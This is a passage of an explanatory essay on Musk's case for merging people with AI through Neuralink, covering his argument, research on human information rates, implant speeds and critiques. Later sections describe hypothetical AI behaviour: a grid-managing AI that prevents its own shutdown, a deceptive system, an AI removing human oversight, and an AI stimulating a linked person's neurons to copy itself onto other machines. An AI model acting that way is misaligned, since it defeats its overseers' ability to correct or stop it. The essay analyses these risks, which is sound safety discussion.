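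In *More criticism of Neuralink* (Freethought Blogs, 2017), the biologist PZ Myers quoted Regalado with approval and asked why billionaires got away with promises that people would condemn in a preacher. His readers disagreed about who was responsible for the promises. One thought Urban had pushed a sensible engineering team into wild speculation. Another replied that Musk had picked a writer with a history of glowing articles, and that the essay was a press strategy presented as an independent blog post. Both had a point, since the team had been reluctant to talk about the distant future, but Musk's office had approached Urban.

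New Savanna's *If you want a nice primer on how the brain works* (2020) recommended the essay as an introduction to the brain, but advised readers to treat the whole-brain interface in Part 5 as science fiction.

Regalado and Myers mainly attacked the engineering, the schedule and the ethics of operating on healthy people. Hill paid more attention to the reasoning about AI. He also thought Urban was "besotted" with Musk and should have cut two-thirds of the text. Before the essay came out, Hill had wondered whether Neuralink was a defence against AI or a surrender to it. After reading the essay, he decided Neuralink was both, because Musk still thought AI could destroy humanity but had given up on stopping it and wanted people to join it instead. Hill was inclined to agree that nobody could stop AI, but he objected to Musk's remedy because he thought people should try to become less like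 cyborgs.

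## How is symbiosis supposed to reduce the danger from AI?

Musk never wrote down his case for merging with AI as a step-by-step argument. Most of it is in the last part of the Wait But Why essay, where Urban alternates between long quotations from Musk and his own attempts to explain them. Interviews that Musk gave between 2016 and 2019 fill some of the gaps. Put in order, the steps run as follows:

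1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. Nobody is going to stop this.
3. An AI that remains separate from people is more likely to turn on them.
4. Slow communication between people and computers keeps AI separate.
5. A fast enough interface would make AI part of the person using it.
6. If everyone who wants such an interface can have one, people will hold AI power jointly, and no single person, company or machine will be able to dominate the rest.
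7. Therefore people should build the interface, and they should do it before superintelligence gets too far ahead.

### Why Musk saw merging as the best choice left

Musk thought it obvious that AI would surpass people. As evidence, he told Urban that a year after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, it was beating 50 of the best players every time. He ranked contests by their "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of different things a player can do. Go has more than chess, and a video game such as Dota 2 has far more than Go. AI could not yet win at Dota 2 in 2017, but Musk expected that it would, and that the same progress would eventually extend from games to reality, which has the most degrees of freedom. He was right about Dota 2, since an OpenAI program beat the reigning world champions in 2019. The step from games to reality is much larger, because most of life lacks the fixed rules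 and score of a game.

The claim that nobody will stop AI is about what people will do, which may differ from what they could do. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He went on to suggest that someone other than Google should develop it first. Urban reached the same conclusion about stopping AI through his metaphor of the Human Colossus, which nobody can tell to stop.

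Urban begins explaining why a more intelligent AI would do harm with how people treat animals. Intelligence gives people power over other species, and they do much of their damage without ill will, because an animal is in the way. Musk compared people to apes in a November 2018 interview. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into zoos and narrow stretches of jungle, and that this was "one possible outcome for us".

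Musk added that the danger depends on how separate AI is from people, as well as on how intelligent it is. He asked Urban how anyone could ensure that the goals of separate and vastly more intelligent AIs did not conflict with humanity's interests. Musk had no solution to this alignment problem, and proposed to get around it by making sure that AI was not separate from people. Urban wrote that Musk thought people's only good option, in a world made up of AI and "everyone else", was to be AI.

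Musk had sounded less certain a few months earlier. When Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, asked him what a positive future with AI would look like, Musk called his answer a hopeful prediction rather than a prescription. He said merging was the best option he could think of, but that somebody else might come up with a better one.

### People with phones as cyborgs

Musk's name for the interface, the digital tertiary layer, has two meanings in the essay. In the physical sense, a whole-brain interface would be new hardware in the head, alongside the limbic system and the cortex.

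Musk argued that people already have such a layer outside their bodies, in their phones and computers. He said one person with a laptop could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators. He also said that anyone can make a free video call to the other side of the world or broadcast to millions, which the president of the United States could not do twenty years earlier, and that people who leave their phone at home feel something like the loss of a limb. Musk concluded that people are already cyborgs, part human and part machine.

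Urban supported the claim by comparing phones with vocal cords. Both are tools for getting a thought from one brain to another, and he saw no reason why it should matter whether the tool is in a person's hand or throat. On this view, people are cyborgs because of their abilities, whether those come from inside or outside the skull. Putting the device inside the head would then only improve a connection people already have. Musk thought that connection had recently got worse because people had switched from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs.

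Musk's claim that people with phones are already cyborgs makes an implant seem less strange, but it does not show that an implant would protect anyone. He expects AI to leave those people behind anyway, so any protection has to come from what a faster connection would add.

### An AI that feels like oneself

The other meaning of the tertiary layer concerns experience. Urban wrote that people are aware of the limbic system's activity, as hunger or fear, rather than its tissue. They experience activity in the cortex as thoughts, and would likewise experience the tertiary layer as the information flowing through the electrodes. Much of that information would come from an AI system adapted to the individual and running on remote computers, so the head would contain only the connection.

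Musk believed that a person could come to experience this AI as part of themselves. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban. Hungry people say "I'm hungry" and don't attribute the hunger to their limbic system. By Urban's account, Musk thought that someone whose AI had just solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it. If the AI disagreed with a plan, the person would feel in two minds, as when part of them wants to work and another part wants to procrastinate.

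According to Musk, whether symbiosis reduces the danger depends on how fast people and AI can communicate. If communication is too slow, the AI will "go by itself", because waiting for a person to type would be pointless. The faster the link, the more closely the person and the AI are integrated, until the AI has the same relationship to the cortex that the cortex has to the limbic system.

Musk kept returning to that comparison because it was his only example of a more intelligent system living safely with a less intelligent one. He told Altman that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of their cortex or their limbic system. In a 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Inverse reported, he imagined a third layer of digital superintelligence that would be "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" but still coexist with it peacefully.

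Musk also explained why the more intelligent layer might serve the others. In remarks from 2018 collected by organism.earth, he said the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system", although people may think the thinking part is in charge. Someone who spends a week planning a holiday, for example, uses a lot of reasoning to satisfy a fairly simple desire. If the pattern held for a third layer, the desires would still come from people, and the AI would work out how to satisfy them.

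But the cortex also restrains the limbic system, as when a person on a diet wants cake but decides not to eat it. Inverse, summarizing the Fridman conversation, describes the cortex as trying to control the limbic system. An AI that restrained a person in the same way would overrule the person's wishes whenever it judged them unwise. Musk's argument therefore depends on the cortex mainly serving the limbic system, and on the AI serving the person in the same way.

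### Three outcomes Musk wanted to avoid

Musk often mentioned several dangers in one breath, but the interface would have to do something different about each of them.

The first danger is a rogue AI. Suppose engineers put an AI in charge of a national power grid and ask it to prevent blackouts, and it concludes that it will do this best if nobody can switch it off. If the engineers can only read its reports and type replies, it can carry out a thousand steps before they object to one. Musk expected a fast interface to remove this delay. The AI's plan would form as part of the engineers' own thinking, and their alarm would count against it as a person's scruples count against a tempting idea.

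The second danger is an AI monopoly. A government with the only advanced AI could use it to anticipate every move its opponents made. If the opponents also had AI built into their thinking, they could anticipate the government's moves. Musk had this danger in mind when he described symbiosis to Axios as a "democratization of intelligence", which would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence in a purely digital form.

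In the 2016 interview with Altman, Musk stressed the danger of monopoly. He was less concerned that AI would develop a will of its own at the outset than that somebody would use it badly, and he thought even a well-meaning owner might lose it to a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency. If anyone who wanted to could become a symbiote, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI, collectively". He repeated this claim in Dubai five months later. In the interview, he seems to have used "the control problem" to mean who controls AI, whereas researchers usually mean whether anyone can. By the spring of 2017 he was telling Urban about both problems.

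The third danger, being left behind, remains even if AI is friendly and nobody monopolises it. For example, a medical researcher's AI might answer in an afternoon every question she could have worked on in her career. Her patients would benefit, but she would have nothing left to contribute and couldn't follow how the AI reached its answers. By Musk's reasoning, the interface would let her understand each discovery as it happened and feel that she had made it. At Neuralink's launch event, he said that "even under a benign AI, we will be left behind", and that a high-bandwidth interface would give people the option to "go along for the ride" (SiliconANGLE, 2019).

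"Going along for the ride" is a much weaker promise than "we are the AI", since a passenger is not necessarily steering. But the danger is also much smaller. Musk told Urban that people might end up as house cats, then added that this would be a good outcome, presumably compared with the other two.

### Everyone from Krypton

Interfaces would safeguard against a monopoly only if many people had them, since a single person with one might well become the monopolist. Musk compared this to Superman, who comes from the planet Krypton and has enormous powers on Earth. He told Urban that a single Superman with the personality of Hitler would be a problem, but that there would be no difficulty if everyone were from Krypton. Nobody could then rule by strength, because everyone would be equally strong.

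Urban restated the idea using a magic wand that gives its owner power over everyone else, including the power to stop others from making wands. The outcome depends on how far ahead the first inventor is. If a laboratory publishes everything it learns, thousands of other wands will be nearly finished when somebody completes the first. Urban acknowledged the serious drawback that bad people can read the published work too.

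Musk argued that bad AI systems would be outnumbered. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, reproduces a passage from Isaacson's biography in which Musk tells Wired that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". According to the passage, a large collection of independent AI systems would stop the bad ones, just as people already work together to stop criminals. This argument assumes that defending against a superhuman attack is not much harder than carrying one out.

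Musk compared this to choosing democracy over dictatorship. He told Urban that a wise and good king might govern better than any parliament, but that most dictators have been "quite horrible". With so much power at stake, he preferred a system that would probably be mediocre to one that might be wonderful or catastrophic.

In Musk's plan, OpenAI's job was to spread AI widely, but its founding statement contained both parts of the plan. In December 2015, six months before Neuralink existed, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. A research laboratory could work on distribution by publishing its results, but it could not make a program an extension of somebody's will in the strong sense Musk had in mind. He told Altman that OpenAI's work would have to be combined with a high-bandwidth interface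 to the cortex. Urban used Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people to explain this division of labour. OpenAI would ensure that people in general made AI and that it served them, and Neuralink would make it part of them.

The plan needed both organisations. If only OpenAI had succeeded, billions of people might have owned AI systems that they were too slow to supervise, and the systems, rather than their owners, would have had the superhuman powers. Success by Neuralink alone might have given billions of people an excellent connection to an AI that belonged to one company.

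On its mission page from around the time of the essay, OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of advanced AI as widely and evenly as possible, but no longer mentioned spreading the AI itself. The difference matters for Musk's argument because people could receive those benefits and still be as dependent on AI as house cats are on their owners. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to have OpenAI folded into Tesla in 2018, was refused, and broke with it. A friend at OpenAI laughed when Greenspun asked in 2023 whether he could download the source code and tinker with it.

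### Forecasts, engineering and claims about minds

Some of Musk's premises are forecasts. He expects that AI will far surpass people, that nobody will stop it, and that billions of people will want the interface and be able to get it. People can check the first two by watching what AI systems can do and what governments and companies decide. Musk told Urban that "everyone who wants to have this AI extension of themselves could have one", but whether billions of people get one depends on prices, regulators and people's willingness to have surgery.

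It is an engineering question whether a device can carry enough information in and out of the brain, safely and for decades. Neuralink could make progress on it by building better electrodes and trying them in patients.

The remaining two premises are about minds. The first is that an AI is more likely to turn on people when it is separate from them, and the second is that people will experience an AI as themselves once the connection is fast enough. Engineers can measure how many bits per second a link carries, but they could not determine from that figure alone when a tool becomes part of a person. The claim that slow communication keeps AI separate is therefore only partly about engineering.

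Musk also seems to have assumed, without saying so, that an AI that feels like part of a person will act on that person's will. He used "symbiosis" to mean both, but the quotations in Urban's essay are mostly about how the AI would feel to the person. Urban's own example of procrastination shows that this assumption can fail. The urge to put off work is part of the person who has it, yet it regularly stops them from doing what they have decided to do.

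How much of the argument someone has to accept depends on which danger worries them. To counter a monopoly, people would need AI about as powerful as the monopolist's and a quick way of using it, but would not need to experience it as themselves. Someone worried only about being left behind doesn't have to believe that AI will ever turn against people. Protection against a rogue AI relies most heavily on the claims about minds, because in that case the merger itself has to keep the AI from acting against people.

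### What would make the interface a hedge?

In finance, a hedge is an investment that pays off when another does badly, such as a contract an airline buys that gains value when fuel prices jump. The main efforts to make AI safe are alignment research, regulation and careful work by the laboratories. Neuralink's interface is a hedge if it would still protect people after those efforts had failed.

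Musk's plan for Mars easily fits this definition. A self-sufficient colony would be useful after a catastrophe on Earth because it would be far away. Neuralink, by contrast, would have to protect people by connecting them as closely as possible to AI, the source of the danger, which makes the conditions for a successful hedge harder to meet.

The most important condition is that the merger must make an AI safe when nothing else has. If people could safely connect only to an AI whose goals were already good, the interface would not protect them from one whose goals were bad, which is the danger it was meant to reduce. It could then only supplement a solution to the alignment problem, which people would still have to find.

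People linked to AIs would also have to contend with unlinked ones, because somebody could always build a powerful system and connect it to nobody. Either everyone would have to refrain from doing this, or people merged with AI would have to be strong enough together to contain the result. Urban thought merged people would be safer because they could think with AI, defend themselves with it and understand it from the inside, and because their AIs would have many different goals. The interface would work as a hedge against monopoly only if people also had an independent AI to connect to, since a monopolist who controlled the only advanced system would decide what came through everyone else's electrodes.

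For the hedge to work, the interface must also be ready before the disaster it is meant to protect against. Musk told Urban that he didn't want digital superintelligence to develop too far before a merged interface was possible, and he had ruled out improving people through genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up. Finally, the interface must not make the disaster more likely, for example by giving a hostile AI access to people's brains.

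The danger of being left behind by a benign AI arises only if other safety efforts have succeeded or were never needed. In that case, the interface would be a way for people to get more out of a good outcome rather than a hedge against a bad one.

The case for the interface as a hedge does not depend on it being likely to work. People buy fire insurance even though they expect their house to survive, and a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a great deal. Musk told Urban that the interface would not solve every problem and called it "directionally correct", a much weaker claim than his earlier one that it would solve the control problem. But even the weaker claim requires that people with the interface be safer than people without it when alignment has failed.

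## Is slow human communication really the problem?

Musk's plan for keeping AI close to people depends on what makes human communication slow. He thought the limit was how fast people can type and speak, and expected a direct connection to the cortex to let them communicate at closer to the speed of thought. But if thinking itself is slow, a faster connection would do little to speed up communication.

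### How to count the bits in a sentence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three well-chosen questions always identify it. When some options are more likely than others, the average number of bits falls. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, gave the general formula for this average: H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all of them.

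Written English is predictable. A reader who gets as far as "the next let" can guess how the word ends, so the last letters add almost no information. Shannon estimated that a character of English carries only about one bit.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used that estimate to work out the rate for an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, taking a word as five characters:

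2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The result depends heavily on the figure of one bit per character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.75 bits, and the same typist would produce nearly 48 bits per second. But typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they type random letters.

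Dividing any speed in words per minute by 12 gives bits per second on the same measure. The 160 words per minute recommended for a clear spoken presentation is about 13 bits per second. Most people type much more slowly than the typist in the example. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second. Musk's Dubai figure of about 10 bits per second was therefore reasonable for a fast typist or an ordinary speaker. Other ways of counting give higher numbers. One analysis of speech in 17 languages arrived at 39 bits per second, though it did not subtract all the redundancy in language.

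### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, agree with Musk about how slowly people communicate but disagree about the cause. Meister wanted basic numbers about the brain for an introductory class and found that nobody had determined how fast information flows through the nervous system. He and Zheng, his graduate student, collected measurements from most of a century of research and from competitive games.

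Zheng and Meister start with a task that has a correct result, which lets them separate actions that matter from variations that don't. In typing, pressing a different key is a different action, but pressing the same key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is the same action with some noise. They define the information as I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero. Meister gave The Transmitter a simpler version: a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, which makes 10 bits.

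A typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, with about 5.5 seconds spent studying the cube and a little over seven solving it. He therefore took in roughly 12 bits per second. If hands were the main limit, studying the cube should have been far quicker than turning it.

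Memory contests depend even less on hand speed. In one event, contestants study ones and zeros for five minutes, then have fifteen minutes to reproduce them. The record is 1,467 digits, or about 5 bits per second of study. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards managed about 18 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft press keys very fast but reach perhaps 17, because most of their keystrokes repeat a few common commands. The full list runs from about 5 bits per second for simple choices between lights to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

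*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) had already used a different method and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Cognitive control is the set of processes that select what reaches the conscious mind. The researchers varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long participants saw it, then fitted a model to the accuracy of the participants' answers.

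The senses take in information much faster. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this considerably, but the optic nerve can still carry up to 100 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister use the term "sifting number" for the ratio between what the senses gather and what a person uses, and estimate it at about 100 million. They do not know why it is so large. Much of the brain handles many signals in parallel, yet people seem to think about one thing at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The usual explanation is a bottleneck somewhere in the brain, but nobody has identified it convincingly.

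These results contradict Musk's claim at the Code Conference that people are "particularly output bound". He was right that their senses take in far more information than their fingers can output. But people discard nearly all of that input, and they use the rest at about the same rate as they express information.

In a section headed "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister quote Musk saying in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow. They think he has made a common mistake about his own mind. A person could do or think any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, so it feels as if all of them are present at once and only slow speech holds them back. In fact they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any number of electrodes, and they suggest that he use a telephone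 instead.

Nobody has tested that prediction, which extends results from ordinary brains and bodies to a connection that does not exist. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He was right to say "may", because nobody knows what causes the limit or whether an implant would leave it in place.

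### What the count leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a two-page reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

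In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain-implant company that competes with Neuralink, accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for decisions. But he calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if each of 14 joint groups can be in ten positions and is sampled ten times a second. That figure treats every posture as equally likely, which Zheng and Meister would not do, since most of the variation makes no difference to what the person is trying to achieve.

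Angle's better argument is that people need a lot of data to experience an activity, even if they need very little to take part in it. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses one bit. A paralysed player could take part by hearing "It's a cat" and answering "Left", but would miss the throwing, the watching and most of the fun. Angle is arguing for implants that carry a lot of data, which his company sells, and he makes a good case for using them to restore sight and movement. But that case does little to support Musk's argument, which was about how fast people could tell an AI what they wanted. Angle himself writes that the findings seem to "upend" the story that slow input and output hold people back.

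The objection that most helps Musk is that behaviour may be a poor guide to how much is going on in someone's head. Every measurement that Zheng and Meister collected relies on something a person did. Their method can't assign a rate to dreaming, because dreaming has no correct result. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that existing measurements don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and says its size has to be determined by experiment.

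Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, doubts that such a stream would be faster by several orders of magnitude. He distinguishes the number of signals a device can record, the number of brain states a computer can tell apart, and the rate at which a person can choose and confirm what they mean. More electrodes directly increase the number of signals recorded. They also improve the other two up to a point, by reducing errors and sparing people the effort of moving, but a person still has to form the next intention.

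He also has an explanation for why people can do complicated things with so few bits. Someone turning a face of a Rubik's cube makes one decision. Practised movements, reflexes, touch and the cube's mechanism complete the turn without any further choice. An implant could bypass the hand, but the decision would take just as long.

A good enough implant could still pick up much that people never express. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion, error signals and actions that someone prepares and then abandons. An AI with access to all this might receive thousands of bits per second about its user. Musk could say he had this sort of connection in mind, since the limbic system does not send the cortex explicit instructions. But a word active in the brain may be only one of several candidates, and the person may be about to abandon a movement. The AI would learn about the person faster than the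 person could tell it which signals to act on.

### How fast are the interfaces so far?

Researchers measure cursor control using methods that go back to the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how the psychologist Paul Fitts expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, assigning more bits to smaller and more distant targets, and divided it by the time taken to reach the target. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* applies this measure to a headband that controls a cursor without surgery. People reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, and between 0.3 and 0.5 with the headband.

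Implants do much better. Neuralink tests its users with a game in which they click on one square of a large grid. With 900 squares, each correct choice is worth nearly 10 bits, so 49 correct choices a minute come to 8 bits per second. In 2024 the company reported that Noland Arbaugh, its first implant patient, had reached 8 bits per second, while its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Bits are calculated differently in the grid game and in Fitts's measure, so Arbaugh's score isn't directly comparable with the headband's. Comparing him with the engineers is fairer, although both figures come from the company.

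Implants can also decode writing and speech. In 2021 an academic team decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters per minute. Two years later another system decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute. Converting these speeds in the same way as the typist's gives the following rates, before any allowance for errors:

| Way of producing English | Words per minute | Bits per second |
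|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Advanced typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Angle claims that implants already match average typing and texting speeds, and the 2023 result supports him on typing. That is an enormous gain for someone who can't speak or move. But Musk's argument is about healthy people, and none of these systems let a person communicate faster than an able-bodied person can talk. They were catching up with the mouse, the keyboard and the voice, which Musk considered too slow.

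Implants may still get faster than this. Early devices recorded from very few neurons, and better ones should make fewer mistakes that need correcting. Prediction by the decoder can also add some speed. But if the limit were mainly in the hands and mouth, a device that bypassed them should eventually become much faster than ordinary speech. A healthy volunteer making deliberate choices through an implant at several hundred bits per second would be strong evidence for Musk's view.

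People may make decisions at 10 bits per second, but Angle also argues that a device must record more than that to read them. He compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to extract a few characters from its number plate. Having many electrodes is therefore useful even if Zheng and Meister are right, because they make the reading more accurate.

### What a thousandfold gain would leave

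Urban pointed out that even a much better interface would leave people vastly slower than computers, a difficulty that does not depend on any theory of the brain. Musk replied that more bandwidth was still "directionally correct".

In the figures Musk gave in Dubai, a computer communicates at a trillion bits per second and a person at 10, so the computer is 100 billion times as fast. If an interface made the person a thousand times faster, the computer would still be 100 million times as fast. A person would need about 3,200 years to send what the computer could send in one second, or a little over three years with the interface.

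Musk wanted more bandwidth because he thought an AI would not wait for slow people, but it is hard to see why an AI that wouldn't wait 3,200 years would wait three. More speed helps only if it makes the wait short enough to be worthwhile for the AI, and Musk never said how short that is. Existing evidence could support a smaller gain, from 10 bits per second to perhaps 50, which would still leave a wait of over 600 years.

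The comparison is also unfair to people because the two figures measure different things. The trillion includes everything that passes along a channel, useful or not, while the 10 includes only what matters to a task. One human eye takes in more than a billion bits per second by the first measure, and most of the trillion would not count by the second. Streaming a high-definition film takes about 5 million bits per second, but Zheng and Meister estimate that a viewer extracts no more than about 10 bits per second from it. An AI that wrote 100 words per second, far faster than anyone can read, would produce 500 bits per second by the measure that gives the typist 10.

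Machines would still be well ahead. Tournament organisers let computer programs play StarCraft against people only if the programs act no faster than people can sustain. Zheng and Meister expect roads to be rebuilt one day for vehicles that think at thousands of bits per second, and they advise people to stay off them, as snails should stay off highways. But a person who could think and communicate at 10,000 bits per second would keep up with such a vehicle. The fairer comparison therefore makes Musk's goal look less hopeless, provided the brain can supply information at that rate.

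At one bit per character, 10,000 bits per second is 120,000 words a minute. A wire might carry that easily, but the person using it would have to think up the equivalent of a long novel every minute. Nothing anyone has measured suggests that people can do this, and an interface that only moved information faster would not enable them to.

People may not need to communicate at anything like that rate to direct a machine. Zheng and Meister suggest that someone with paralysis could operate an exoskeleton by saying "Siri: sip beer" and leave the details to the software. A passenger can likewise send a self-driving car across a city with a single address. The better the software predicts what people want, the fewer words they need. The hard part of supervising a very capable AI may be following what it is doing, which depends on how fast people can take in and understand its reports. Reading,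 at 28 to 45 bits per second, is one of the fastest activities on Zheng and Meister's list, so here too an implant would have to improve comprehension as well as delivery.

### Do words lose most of a thought?

Musk also complained that language is inaccurate as well as slow. He and Urban described words as a compressed version of thought. Compression can discard detail permanently, as when a phone shrinks a photo to save space. According to Wait But Why, Musk said he could picture a bouquet of flowers very clearly but would need a lot of words to give anyone else even an approximation of it. Urban added that when ten people say "I'm sad", they mean ten different things. Musk's "consensual telepathy" was meant to avoid this loss.

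Language leaves things out, but it works because listeners already know most of what they need. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's language, history and surroundings, since the words only have to indicate which part of that shared knowledge has changed. Two engineers who have spent a year on the same bridge can settle a design change with "use the other joint", which would take an hour to explain to a stranger. Much of the loss Musk complained of therefore depends on who is listening, and it is greatest between people who have the least in common.

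The thought may contain less detail than it seems to. People feel that they see a whole room sharply and in colour, but their vision is poor a few degrees away from where they are looking. Psychologists call this subjective inflation. Zheng and Meister suggest testing it at a dinner party by asking the guests to close their eyes and describe the scene they were just looking at. They also discuss an artist who draws entire cities after a helicopter flight. His drawings are impressive, though not correct in every detail. Even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, from a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second.

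Musk's bouquet may be like this. Someone can think their mental picture is complete and still be unable to say how many petals the nearest rose has. If the picture never included the petals, describing the picture didn't lose them. This is only suggestive, because people may experience more than they can report. Angle insists that raw sensation is part of conscious experience, and it is hard to deny that reading about the Grand Canyon falls short of seeing it. But the canyon is something people see, whereas Musk was talking about ideas they produce themselves.

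Sending a thought without words would also require another brain to receive it. Decoders have reconstructed some of the meaning of sentences that people heard or only imagined, without the person speaking, but getting meaning into another brain is harder. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would not produce a second pianist, because the pattern would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. He limits the argument to physical skills and leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer. But Sabes, a member of Neuralink's founding team, had said that replaying a recorded pattern does not work even in the same brain. If every brain represents a bouquet in its own way, software would have to translate between them, and that translation might lose information too.

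Accuracy could matter more than speed in reducing the danger from AI. Engineers who ask an AI to prevent blackouts leave out hundreds of things they would not want it to do, and an interface that conveyed their wishes more fully would make misunderstandings less likely. But it could convey only the wishes they had. If the engineers had never considered that the AI might stop people from switching it off, the interface could not convey an objection to that.

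## Would linking people to AI make AI safer?

Even if engineers solved every problem of speed and surgery, so that a healthy person could exchange thoughts with an AI as fast as either could produce them, Musk's case would be incomplete. The link would also have to make the AI act on the person's wishes, and the person would have to remain the same person after merging with it. To prevent an AI monopoly, billions of people would also need to have roughly equal power and use it to restrain one another.

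### A faster link and the AI's goals

An AI system gets its goals, or whatever in it works like goals, from how its developers build and train it. Connecting a brain to it afterwards lets the person and the system communicate better, but it is hard to see why that would change those goals. A person might understand a deceptive system's messages more clearly without the system becoming any more honest.

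In 2021 niplav, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, looked for a clear account of how merging with AI would make it safe and couldn't find one, so niplav collected the arguments on both sides in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. The main objection was that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its internal workings and test its behaviour. An implant would make all this faster, which doesn't help much if none of it makes a dangerous AI safe.

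niplav adds that the advantage is only a constant factor. If an interface makes supervisors twice as effective, the benefit disappears once the AI has become twice as capable. More generally, a *k*-fold gain lasts for log₂ *k* doublings of the AI's ability, so even a thousandfold gain would last for only about ten. This treats ability as a single number, which it isn't, and niplav concedes that enough extra interaction can amount to a different kind of interaction. Engineers who see a plan to disable the off switch while it is forming can object in time, and engineers who read about it the next day can't. But their objection is useful only if the AI lets them stop it.

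niplav expects an AI whose goals conflict with the engineers' to have a reason to remove the human from the partnership, or at least the human's power to overrule it. The argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal as far as it possibly can, and many AI systems may not be like that. Still, an AI of that kind is exactly what Musk wanted protection from.

Connecting such an AI to a brain might even help it. Safety plans often assume that people would at first keep a new AI on a computer with few ways to act on the world. An AI that could stimulate someone's neurons might take control of that person and make them copy it onto other machines. People have some resistance to manipulation through speech and text, because other people have always tried to manipulate them that way. As niplav points out, nothing comparable has prepared the brain for a direct attack on its neurons. A link that only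 reads from the brain avoids this danger, although the AI would still learn a lot about human psychology from it. But Musk's symbiosis also requires writing to the brain, because people are supposed to experience the AI's answers as their own thoughts.

niplav calls Musk's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system "leaky", because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals, which is what an unaligned AI would be. Musk had actually cast the cortex as the more intelligent partner, but swapping the roles doesn't help much. The two evolved together in the same bodies, and whatever killed one killed the other, so evolution favoured a cortex that kept the whole animal alive. They also develop together from before birth. An AI that a company trains in a data centre has no such history with its user, and it would keep running if the user died.

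The arrangement is imperfect even within one brain. People use contraception to satisfy their sex drive while preventing the pregnancies it evolved to produce, and they take drugs to quiet fear or pain. An AI with more effective tools than drugs might similarly satisfy or quiet the drives of the person it was linked to without serving their purpose.

### Could linked people keep up?

Some writers hope instead that implants could make people intelligent enough to supervise advanced AI, work out how to align it, or do without it. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as a solution to AI safety and groups implants with software copies of human brains. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the technologist Trent McConaghy presents human superintelligence as a second path alongside artificial superintelligence, and calls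 the idea of speeding up work on interfaces "bci/acc".

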